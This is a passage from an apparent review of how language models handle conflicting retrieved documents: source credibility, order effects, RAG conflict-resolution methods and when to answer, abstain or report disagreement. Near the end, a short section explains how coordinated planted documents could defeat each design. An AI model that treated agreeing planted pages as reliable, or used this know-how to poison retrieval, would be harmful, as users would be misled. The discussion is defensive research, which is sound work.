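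A one-line claim also differs from a search result, and a model might reasonably discount a user's unsupported statement about what a website said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that they had searched the web, and either presented the claim as a search result or stated that the model had verified what the site said. Source discernment did not change significantly, staying between .002 and .037. However, each prompt still contained only one claim, without an article, an author or evidence. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

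### Why the two studies differ

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. These models showed clear source preferences in the test with fictional tables, but their source discernment on real news sites was .029 and .019.

The studies tested different kinds of credibility. Schuster and colleagues compared a government or newspaper with an individual, using labels that made the type obvious. All 132 sources in the other study were news sites, so a model could follow the hierarchy of source types perfectly and still treat them all alike. To do better, it would need information about which sites are accurate.

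The fictional test was also more sensitive. Its two claims were equally plausible, the model had no prior information about the subject, and the measure could detect a shift of a few percentage points even if the model's choice stayed the same. In the news test, the model's own answer could outweigh the site's name, and four fifths of the claims were wrong by a factor of two or three. Rejecting an absurd number from a good newspaper is sensible, but it lowers the model's source discernment.

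Another study makes it less likely that models are indifferent to real outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet labels, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models had strong preferences, including GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which both scored close to zero on source discernment. Strong preferences were also similar across models. Telling models to disregard the source had little effect.

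A preference for certain outlets is useful only if those outlets are more accurate, and Khan and colleagues did not test that. They found that the preferences often suited the subject. When choosing readings for a seminar, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. But the preferences were easy to change. GPT-4.1-nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck.

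A source can fit a subject without being reliable on it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and models rated the credibility of empty New Age statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible (4.34 against 3.69), but the models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. The models gave the spiritual leader much lower ratings for equally empty statements that used the vocabulary of physics.

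The two main studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Models respond to visible signs of status, such as an official name or a large readership, and both studies found that popularity matters. Neither found good evidence that models favour sources for their accuracy. Schuster and colleagues could not have done so, because they used invented sources, which have no record of accuracy. A more direct test would show models equally plausible claims from two real news sites that are equally popular but unequally reliable.

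### Abandoning correct answers

In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models abandoned 28% of their correct answers when a site contradicted them. The figure was 8% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that ignored every claim would keep all its correct answers but never correct a wrong one, so the trials where the first answer was wrong matter too. In those trials, models moved towards the truth about as often as away from it (21.3% and 22.1% of all trials), and otherwise did not move.

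These proportions depend on the share of claims that are false, which was set at 80%. The same issue affects ClashEval, a 2024 test of conflicts with memory by Wu, Wu and Zou. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reran the test with Llama-3.1-8B and notes that 89% of its records contain an altered document, so a method can do well by ignoring documents. When Llama read an altered document in the ordinary way, its rate of wrong answers was 55 percentage points higher than its rate of right ones. But it had few correct answers from memory to abandon. A method that used only the model's memory was right on 14.3% of the altered records, wrong on 23.8%, and abstained on the rest.

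Models can also abandon answers they seem to know well. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. A model's consistency in giving an answer is therefore weak evidence that it will keep that answer when the context is misleading.

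A better sign was whether the model also knew related facts. For example, someone who knows a mathematician's career is less likely to believe that someone else held one of the mathematician's posts. Xu and colleagues scored each question by how often the model correctly answered it and about eight related questions. When simulated peers disagreed with Qwen3-30B, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the highest-scoring 35% of questions and by 28.8 points on the lowest-scoring 35%. A version of the model that reasons before answering lost 11.3 and 22.6 points, respectively.

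Larger models tend to change their answers less. Naphade fitted a curve to ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the curve implies that a model 70 times as large changes its answers about a third less. But size alone is a poor predictor, because it accounted for less than half of the variation. Greater stability is harmful when the model's memory is wrong or out of date.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of related biology experiments one at a time. After each result, the model gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. The change in the log odds measures the weight the model gave to that result, on the same scale as the source weights in a weighted vote. They then checked whether hypotheses turned out to be true as often as these updates implied, and summarized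 the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means that they were too large. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but their updates were also too large. Both could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their probabilities did not score significantly better than answering 50% every time.

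This is compatible with the finding that larger models are harder to persuade. Naphade's questions were about familiar public controversies, while the biology hypotheses were about the effect of a particular drug on a particular gene, where a model has less prior knowledge.

### Relevance and style

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is the best-known early study of what influences models' answers when sources conflict. The researchers gave models two paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a controversial question and recorded which paragraph's answer each model gave. Paragraphs closer in meaning to the question prevailed more often with every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

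*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that text mentioning the subject of a question was significantly more persuasive than text that did not, for at least 83% of the questions with each model. The difference grew with model size. Favoring relevant text is mostly desirable, since text about something else should not change the answer. But a close match to the question is not evidence that the text is true, since anyone can write a false page that closely matches a common search.

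More recent work suggests that the wording around a document also matters. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) compared how a source's description and its position in the prompt affected the answers of Gemma 4, a Google model from 2026. The description shifted the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9 (1.05 nats), and position shifted them by a factor of about 1.3 (0.27 nats). The experiment shows that presentation still affects a newer model, but it does not repeat the 2024 tests of relevance and readability.

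### Order

The order in which a model reads two contradictory documents can change its answer, though it should not. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on 920 biomedical questions. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, and swapping the two documents changed between 11% and 25% of answers. One of the newer models, Qwen3.5-9B, was much less affected by the order. Naphade found a smaller effect, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first.

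Search results are usually ordered by relevance, so a model can be justified in giving the first ones somewhat more weight. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much each retrieved document contributed to the answer. The first documents contributed most when they were in ranked order, but after shuffling, influence was spread evenly across positions. The models in that test apparently responded to the content of the best documents rather than their position.

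These results are compatible because order effects vary with the prompt. In Gemma 4, the effect of position changed at least fivefold depending on the wording of the headers and how much text the two documents shared. Igoe and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-30B reason before answering reduced the advantage of earlier evidence by about half a decibel, or 12% in terms of odds. An order effect measured with one prompt is therefore a poor estimate for another, so developers need to test their own prompts by swapping the order of the documents.

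## Methods for resolving conflicts among retrieved documents

If a developer puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, the language model weighs them itself, and repetition, order and wording can affect the result. Several newer systems divide the work into steps that people can inspect: extract a claim from each document, group equivalent claims, merge duplicates, weigh the sources, combine the evidence and write the answer. Most of these steps have a counterpart in truth discovery. Weighing the sources is the hardest, because five or ten passages contain very little information about how accurate their sources are.

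### From passages to weighted claims

A system can extract claims by asking a language model to answer the question from one document at a time, but the model may answer from memory instead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, gave Llama3-8B trivia questions with irrelevant documents. It should have replied "I don't know", but it gave the correct answer 26% of the time and an invented one 23% of the time. Either answer would distort the rating of a source that never made the claim. The researchers therefore use a second model to check whether the document supports the answer, and replace unsupported answers with "I don't know". This raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 51% to 91%.

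*Knowledge-Based Trust* separated extraction errors from source errors for the same reason. But it relied on running several extraction programs on a very large number of pages. An assistant with only a few passages has to check each answer directly instead.

Grouping equivalent answers carries over well to retrieved documents. Hwang and colleagues put two answers in one group if each implies the other, such as "There are 24 hours in a day" and "Each day has 24 hours". *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) also standardises dates, numbers and names, so that "NYC" and "New York City" count as one claim. Numerical tolerances are harder to set. The stock study by Li and colleagues allowed differences of up to 1% of an attribute's median value. A few passages about one question give no meaningful median, so the developer has to choose a tolerance for each kind of question.

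Copy detection works only partly on retrieved documents. A program can still find passages with the same wording, but the statistical method needs many shared data items and some known mistakes. Any duplicates that remain give the copied claims too much weight, because most ways of combining evidence count each passage as a separate observation.

A system can weigh sources by their record on earlier questions, known facts about them or a language model's rating. *ReliableRAG* (2026) measured how well a small model, GLM-4-Flash, distinguishes credible material from misinformation. The model scored a credible document higher than an unreliable one about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the figure was only 67% for single claims extracted from documents. Extraction evidently removes cues that the model uses, so it makes sense to rate a document before extracting claims from it.

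A weighted vote can combine conflicting claims, but only for questions with a single answer. If a question is ambiguous, a vote discards a correct answer to one of its meanings.

### Rating sources before the question arrives

Hwang and colleagues' RA-RAG system makes up for the shortage of claims by collecting them in advance. The developer prepares questions that the documents can answer and puts each one to every source separately, which produces the table of claims that truth discovery needs. The system then runs the usual loop, starting from equal weights. In each round, it calculates each source's accuracy *A* as the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, ignoring "I don't know". It then sets the source's weight to *NA* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.

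With nine sources, accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give weights of 7.1, 4.4 and −0.1. Unlike the logarithmic weights, these stay finite even if a source matches every accepted answer.

To test this, the researchers built nine artificial sources that each covered about 60% of the questions. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The system used 200 questions to estimate accuracy, so each source gave about 120 answers. If the correct answers were known, that would give a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points for a reliable source. These are the results on another 1,400 questions:

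| Unreliable sources out of nine | Top ten documents in one prompt | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The loop starts from a majority vote but still succeeds when seven of the nine sources are nearly always wrong, because the unreliable sources rarely agreed with each other. Each picked one of nine wrong answers at random, while the reliable sources usually gave the same answer. If all seven had given the same wrong answers, those answers would have won most of the first votes, and the loop would have rated the seven as the best sources.

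The researchers also estimated the accuracy of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. For each claim, the system searched Google News and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the claim was true. The estimated accuracies were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to fact-checkers. The system's verdicts on individual claims were right 94.9%, 93.2% and 79.5% of the time. Calling every post from the X account true would have been right 73.8% of the time, so 79.5% is a small improvement. Hwang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of other coverage of very recent events, and they expect the same difficulty with specialised topics.

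Once the sources have been rated, RA-RAG consults them from the most to the least accurate and stops when four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, it needed 8.7 model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But the ratings become outdated, and a normally reliable account may start spreading falsehoods if someone hacks it.

Later systems handle unfamiliar sources and changing reliability in other ways. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts with a rating for each type of source and multiplies each document's relevance score by the rating for its source type. A document with a relevance of 0.8 and a rating of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below one with a relevance of 0.6 and a rating of 0.9, which scores 0.54. The system adjusts the ratings after each question. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over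 Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes trust between related documents, but it tests this only on artificially generated contradictions.

The shared-memory system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* learns only from conflicts that an outside check has settled. An agent's trust score for a subject is the fraction of its claims on that subject that were correct. New agents start at 0.5, and old scores drift back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month without new results. In a test on synthetic data, using these scores instead of the same neutral score for every agent raised the share of conflicts that the system settled from 33% to 58%, and its accuracy on settled conflicts from 63% to 69%.

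### Agents that each read one document

MADAM-RAG resolves conflicts through discussion instead of source ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each retrieved document to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model. Each agent answers from its own document. Another copy, the aggregator, combines their answers into one and explains it. The agents read this response and may revise their answers. The discussion lasts up to three rounds and ends early if no agent changes its answer.

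In the paper's example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third contains a planted date, 1998. The aggregator should keep the first two dates, because they concern different people, and reject the third.

The researchers built a dataset called RAMDocs to test such mixtures. It has 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. Some documents are irrelevant, and in others the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no planted one. They also used FaithEval, which tests misinformation, and AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguity. With Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were:

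| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |

Astute RAG sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group. Choosing one group helps when some documents contain misinformation, but it hurts when a question has several correct answers.

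On RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG led a single prompt by only nine questions out of 500, although its lead was larger with two other models. The discussion explains only part of the benefit. On FaithEval, MADAM-RAG gained 15.8 points over a single prompt, and 5.3 of those points came from allowing three rounds of discussion instead of one. The rest came from reading the documents separately and then comparing the answers.

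Reading each document separately helps keep a correct answer that appears in only one of them. When the researchers added documents supporting one of two correct answers, the single prompt's score fell by up to 8% because the model increasingly left out the other answer, while MADAM-RAG's score fell less. But when they added up to three documents with the same kind of planted error, every method got much worse. The agents have no record of which sources are accurate, so they can reject a well-written falsehood only if it conflicts with another document or with what the model already knows.

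### Detection, classification and resolution

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first determines whether documents conflict and why, then chooses a remedy. It compares documents in pairs, so five documents require ten comparisons. A small neural network uses their numerical representations to label each pair as having no conflict or a conflict of fact, time or opinion. If the network is less than 70% confident in its conflict detection, a language model decides.

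The remedy for a conflict of time is to prefer the latest document and mention the change, and for a conflict of opinion it is to present each view with its source. For a conflict of fact, a language model scores every document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system then weights each criterion by how much the documents differ on it. If all five documents have the same authority score, authority gets a weight of zero. Finally, each document's rank depends on

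*D*(worst)/(*D*(best) + *D*(worst)),

where the two distances are from the worst and best combinations of scores among the documents.

Unlike source accuracy, these weights measure how much the documents vary on a criterion, not whether documents that score well on it are usually right. If the documents differ mostly in specificity, specificity gets the most weight, even if the most specific document is wrong. In a test of 200 factual conflicts, the method still chose the same document as human judges 82.7% of the time. Simply asking the language model to choose matched the judges 78.3% of the time, a difference of about nine cases.

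ConflictRAG gave correct answers to 68.9% of questions in ConflictQA, where documents contradict what a model learned in training, and to 65.8% in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. A single prompt that asked the same model to identify and resolve conflicts scored 63.1% and 60.5%. Ordinary RAG scored 49.2% and 46.8%. Part of the advantage came from format, because the language model that graded the answers gave higher scores to those with ConflictRAG's annotations. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate a gain of 3.1 to 3.7 points over the single prompt.

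Using a language model for every pair was 95.1% accurate and cost $0.068 per question. The combined detector cost less, at $0.026 per question, but was 90.8% accurate. The small network alone was 89.2% accurate and had no model fees, so the combined detector's calls to the language model added only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

A model can also learn to carry out the whole sequence itself. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four models to judge each document, name the type of conflict and then answer or refuse. They measured refusal with F1, which balances missed refusals against unnecessary ones. Untrained models scored at most .429, while trained models scored at least .826. Models trained on answers alone did worse than those that also learned the intermediate judgements.

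### Keeping disagreement as uncertainty

A weighted vote produces a winner even when the evidence is nearly balanced. EvidentialRAG instead uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a system for combining evidence in which a source can leave part of its belief uncommitted. A language model reads each passage and gives an evidence score *e* to each of the *M* claims that the passages make. The belief in a claim and the uncommitted belief are

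*b* = *e*/*S* and *u* = *M*/*S*, where *S* = (sum of the evidence scores) + *M*.

Suppose one passage gives Everest's height as 29,032 feet, with an evidence score of 8, and another gives 29,029, with a score of 3. There are two claims, so the first passage puts 8/10 = 0.8 on the new height and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The second puts 3/5 = 0.6 on the old height and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Multiplying the beliefs gives four outcomes:

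- Conflict: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Support for the new height only: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Support for the old height only: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- No commitment: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Dempster's original rule discards the conflict of 0.48 and divides the other three numbers by 0.52. EvidentialRAG moves a share λ of the conflict into uncommitted belief and splits the rest between the claims in proportion to their support. The default λ of 0.6 gives an uncommitted belief of 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.37. Setting λ = 1 moves all the conflict into uncommitted belief, as in a rule Yager proposed.

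| Rule | New height | Old height | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| λ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The system answers directly if the uncommitted belief is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is above 0.65. In this example, the system would answer directly under Dempster's rule and mention both heights under either of the other settings.

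In this example, if the system next reads an exact copy of the first passage, the uncommitted belief drops from 0.37 to 0.16, and the system answers without mentioning the disagreement. If it instead reads the two copies first and the passage with the old height last, the uncommitted belief is 0.36, just enough for the system to report the disagreement. Order matters here, unlike with Dempster's rule, because later passages can turn the uncommitted belief from an earlier conflict back into support for one side.

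Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on questions from CRAG, a collection of factual questions, whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. With EvidentialRAG, 34.8% of responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, the best earlier system they tested, and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. Its responses properly acknowledged a conflict 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. Dempster's rule did no better than Corrective RAG on either measure. Setting λ to 1 worked about as well as setting it to 0.6.

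EvidentialRAG also abstained on more questions than Corrective RAG (39.2% versus 25.1%). If abstentions never contain false statements, about 57% of EvidentialRAG's remaining answers contained errors, compared with 60% of Corrective RAG's, so answering less often could explain most of the reduction in errors. The researchers argue against this explanation because a separate measure of factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1. On ordinary CRAG questions, the two systems gave nearly the same share of exactly correct answers (53.8% and 54.1%).

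### When documents contradict the model's memory

ConflictRAG follows the documents whenever they contradict the model's memory. This is sensible if the documents are usually right, but it also makes the model repeat errors it could have recognised. *Don't Pick a Winner*, by Pham and Tran, describes a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a forum joke. Pham and Tran argue that no fixed policy can work well everywhere, because the best choice depends on how often the documents are right.

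Their argument scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. Let π be the share of questions for which the documents give the right answer, among those for which they give any. A fixed rule has some average score *a* when the documents are right and another average *b* when they are wrong. Its overall score is

*S*(π) = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*,

which is a straight line in π. This assumes that only the mix changes between settings, not how hard the right and wrong documents are to recognise.

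For example, always following the documents scores 1 when they are right and −1 when they are wrong, or 2π − 1 overall. Suppose the model's memory is right on 60% of questions regardless of the documents. Always following memory then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2:

| Share of documents that are right | Follow documents | Follow memory | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
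| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best achievable score at each π is the highest of all such lines. Halfway between two values of π, each line's score is the average of its scores at those two values, and neither of these can exceed the best score there. The best score at the midpoint therefore cannot exceed the average of the best scores at the two values, so the curve of best scores is convex. A fixed rule's line touches this curve where the rule is the best choice and lies below it elsewhere. Someone who knows π can stay on the curve by switching rules.

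### Why a large disagreement does not settle the matter

A method called AdaCAD compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the documents. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the more strongly it pushes the answer towards the documents. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same value whichever set comes first.

Suppose the model gives answer X a probability of 90% from memory and 10% after reading a document, with the rest on answer Y. The divergence is 0.37. It is also 0.37 if the model favours Y from memory and X after reading. If X is true, memory is right in the first case and the document is right in the second, but the divergence is the same. By Bayes' rule,

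odds that the document is right = prior odds × Pr(evidence | document right)/Pr(evidence | memory right).

If large disagreements are equally common in both cases, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this, because large disagreements could be more common when memory is right. Pham and Tran checked this with Llama-3.1-8B. When the documents were wrong, AdaCAD's average divergence was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

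On questions where the model knew the answer and the documents were wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, the same model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, and this rate was lower mostly because the model abstained. But when the documents were right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method tested.

### The GRACE benchmark

Pham and Tran built GRACE to vary the documents while keeping the question fixed. Each question comes with four versions of facts from Wikidata, a public database: the correct facts, the facts with a necessary one missing, the facts with a wrong answer substituted, and the correct and wrong facts together. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

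Their own method collects separate evidence about the model's memory. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the retrieved facts, once in the ordinary way and five more times with some randomness. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The model then reports separately what the documents say and what it knows. Finally, a trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and adjusts the answers that came from the documents:

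new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)]/[π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Here π₀ is 0.25, the share of correct contexts in the selector's training data. Suppose the selector assigns a 40% probability to an answer from the documents. If the user states that 90% of the documents are right, the odds increase by a factor of 27 and the probability rises to 95%. If the user states 10%, the probability falls to 18%. The system gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above 50%.

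| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and Tran's method | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| Best baseline | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| TCR | – | 17.0 |
| AdaCAD | – | 15.0 |

The best baseline was a vote among several sampled answers for Qwen and an ordinary prompt for Llama. TCR, introduced in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to use signals about relevance, factual agreement and its own ability to answer. Ye and colleagues reported that it reduced errors caused by misleading documents by 29.3 points compared with ordinary prompting. Pham and Tran had to retrain TCR and fix three faults in the published code, so its low score on GRACE does not clearly contradict that result.

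The method requires a value for π in advance. In the tests with different mixtures of correct and wrong facts, Pham and Tran used the true share. With half of the contexts correct, the method beat the best baseline by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the documents is already the best policy. In practice, a developer could estimate π by checking a sample of retrieved documents. An estimate from 100 documents would have a standard error of about four percentage points if a quarter of them were correct.

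Removing the notes lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, which would put both below the best baseline, so the prior alone does not produce most of the gain. The system needs information about which facts the model is likely to recall correctly as well as how reliable the documents are.

The method helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, which Qwen answered incorrectly from memory 60% of the time, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. On new types of GRACE questions that the model had little knowledge of, the method only tied with the best baseline.

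Pham and Tran also used GRACE to develop the method. They registered their predictions for ClashEval, the outside test in which most documents are altered, before running it. With Llama, the method scored −29.1 on ClashEval, which is 25.6 points better than TCR but worse than abstaining on every question. The selector assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. It had learned from database facts, and its probabilities did not transfer to ordinary passages.

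### Cost, realism and planted documents

The researchers measured cost in different ways, so the figures are only a rough guide:

| Design | Cost per question | Main source of conflicts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 8.7 model calls with 1,000 sources, after rating them in advance | False documents written by GPT-4o-mini |
| MADAM-RAG | Up to about 20 model calls on RAMDocs | Wrong answers substituted in retrieved text |
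| ConflictRAG | $0.026 for detecting conflicts | Ambiguous questions, contradictions of memory and conflicts written by GPT-4o |
| EvidentialRAG | 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG | Unreliable or contradictory retrieved evidence |
| Pham and Tran's method | 5.2 to 6.3 seconds | Wrong facts inserted into database extracts |

Most of these tests use artificial errors, so the correct answer is certain, but the errors can be easy to spot. In GRACE, the substituted answer was "George Washington" in 101 of 675 wrong contexts, including one that made him a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Removing these questions hardly changed the results. More commonly, a substituted name may clash with the rest of the passage, whereas a real outdated page is usually consistent throughout. Mishra and colleagues' benchmark is closer to ordinary use in this respect, since 508 of its 736 questions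 come with documents from live web searches.

Manufactured errors are also usually independent, while someone who plants documents would probably make them agree. Such agreement is a problem for every design. RA-RAG gives little weight to a site with a poor record, but a group of sites can earn a good record by agreeing with one another. MADAM-RAG gives each planted document its own agent. ConflictRAG relies partly on signs of authority and recency that a page's author can imitate, and EvidentialRAG assigns more certainty to a claim with each additional copy. A model's memory is harder to influence after training, but it doesn't protect against false claims about recent events or obscure subjects.

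Limiting each publisher to one vote would reduce the influence gained by running many sites, if the system can tell who controls each site. Rating sites on independently checked answers would also help, because the planted sites could not raise their ratings by agreeing with one another.

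## When an assistant should answer and when it should report the disagreement

After weighing the documents, a system has a favoured answer and, in some designs, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The assistant can state the answer, abstain, or report the rival answers with the support for each. The best choice depends on that probability and on how much a mistake would harm the user.

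### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow analysed the choice between answering and abstaining for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *L*, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability *p*, stating it earns on average

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

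*p* > *L*/(*g* + *L*).

The threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of *L*, the loss from a wrong answer, to *g*, the gain from a right one. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, the cut-off in *Don't Pick a Winner*. It rises to 80% when *L* is four times *g*, and to 95% when *L* is nineteen times *g*.

Abstaining can also do harm, because some people have to act whether or not they get an answer. If abstaining causes a loss of *a*, the threshold for answering falls to (*L* − *a*)/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = *L* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, a 40% chance of being right is enough.

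### Reporting as a third option

A report lists the rival answers and says what supports each. Let *c* be the probability that the truth is among the answers listed, *h* the value of a report that includes it, and *m* the cost of one that doesn't. The report is then worth

*v* = *ch* − (1 − *c*)*m*.

If *v* is positive, stating the favoured answer is better than reporting when

*p* > (*L* + *v*)/(*g* + *L*).

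If *v* is negative, abstaining beats reporting and Chow's original threshold applies.

Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer scores 1. A report of the disagreement scores 0.5 if it includes the truth, because the user still has to choose, and −1 if it doesn't. If the report includes the truth 95% of the time, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.425.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold if the only alternative is to abstain | Threshold if the assistant can also report |
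|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% |
| 19 | 95% | 97% |

The option of reporting raises the threshold for answering most when the penalty for an error is small. The increase is 21 percentage points when the penalty is 1, but only 2 points when it is 19.

The table keeps the penalty for an incomplete report at 1, but in a serious matter, a list that omits the truth could do as much harm as a wrong answer. If the penalty for each is 4, the report is worth 0.275 and the threshold for answering is about 86% instead of 89%. If the penalty for each is 19, the report has a negative value, and the assistant should abstain unless it is more than 95% sure of its answer. A longer list is more likely to include the truth but gives the user more to sort through, so *c* rises while *h* falls.

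### Stakes, reversibility and checking

The value of reporting a disagreement depends on what the user can do with it. Suppose one website gives the last train as 23:10 and another as 23:40. A traveller who sees both times can arrive by 23:10 and catch the train whichever is right, so the report is nearly as useful as the correct time. Two candidate values are much less useful to someone who has to enter a single number on a form.

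*L* depends partly on whether the harm from a wrong answer can be undone. A bad restaurant recommendation spoils one evening, while a wrong drug dose may do permanent harm. When a decision is irreversible and the user can wait, the case for abstaining is also stronger, because better evidence may arrive before they have to decide.

A user's ability to check an answer can lower or raise the threshold for answering directly. Suppose the penalty for an error is 4, but the user catches half of all errors in time, and the penalty for a caught error is only 0.5. The average penalty is then 2.25, and the threshold drops from 89% to 82%. But someone who is good at checking answers is probably also good at choosing between rival answers. If that raises the value of a complete report from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold goes back up to 91%. A user who cannot judge the rival answers gains little from seeing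 them, which favours a direct answer even though that user is also the least likely to notice a mistake.

An assistant seldom knows how much harm a wrong answer would do. The same question about a drug dose may come from a student writing an essay or from a parent about to give the drug to a child. The assistant can ask why the user wants to know, or it can assume the more serious case when the wording is unclear, but then it will sometimes give the student a more cautious reply than necessary.

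### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Chow's rule compares an answer's probability with a threshold, so it requires calibrated probabilities as well as the most likely answer. Calibrated means that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right.

Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to some answers, but only 70% of them are right, and the penalty for an error is 4. In the illustrative example, the system states these answers and scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, when reporting the disagreement would have scored 0.425. Underconfidence also lowers the score. If a system gives 60% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 1, it reports the disagreement and scores 0.425 when stating the answers would have scored 0.8.

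The rule needs probabilities that are calibrated and that also separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. A system that is right on 70% of all questions and gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but with an error penalty of 1, it would report the disagreement every time and score 0.425. Another system with the same accuracy might rate half of its answers at 95% and half at 45%, with both ratings calibrated. It would state the first half and report the disagreement on the rest, for an average score of about 0.66.

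### How well calibrated are current systems?

Pham and Tran ran the most direct test with conflicting sources. On GRACE, their selector's ratings differed from the share of right answers by an average of 2.9 percentage points with Qwen and 5.4 with Llama. These figures assume that the system knows how often the documents are right. The gap widened as the assumed rate moved away from the true one.

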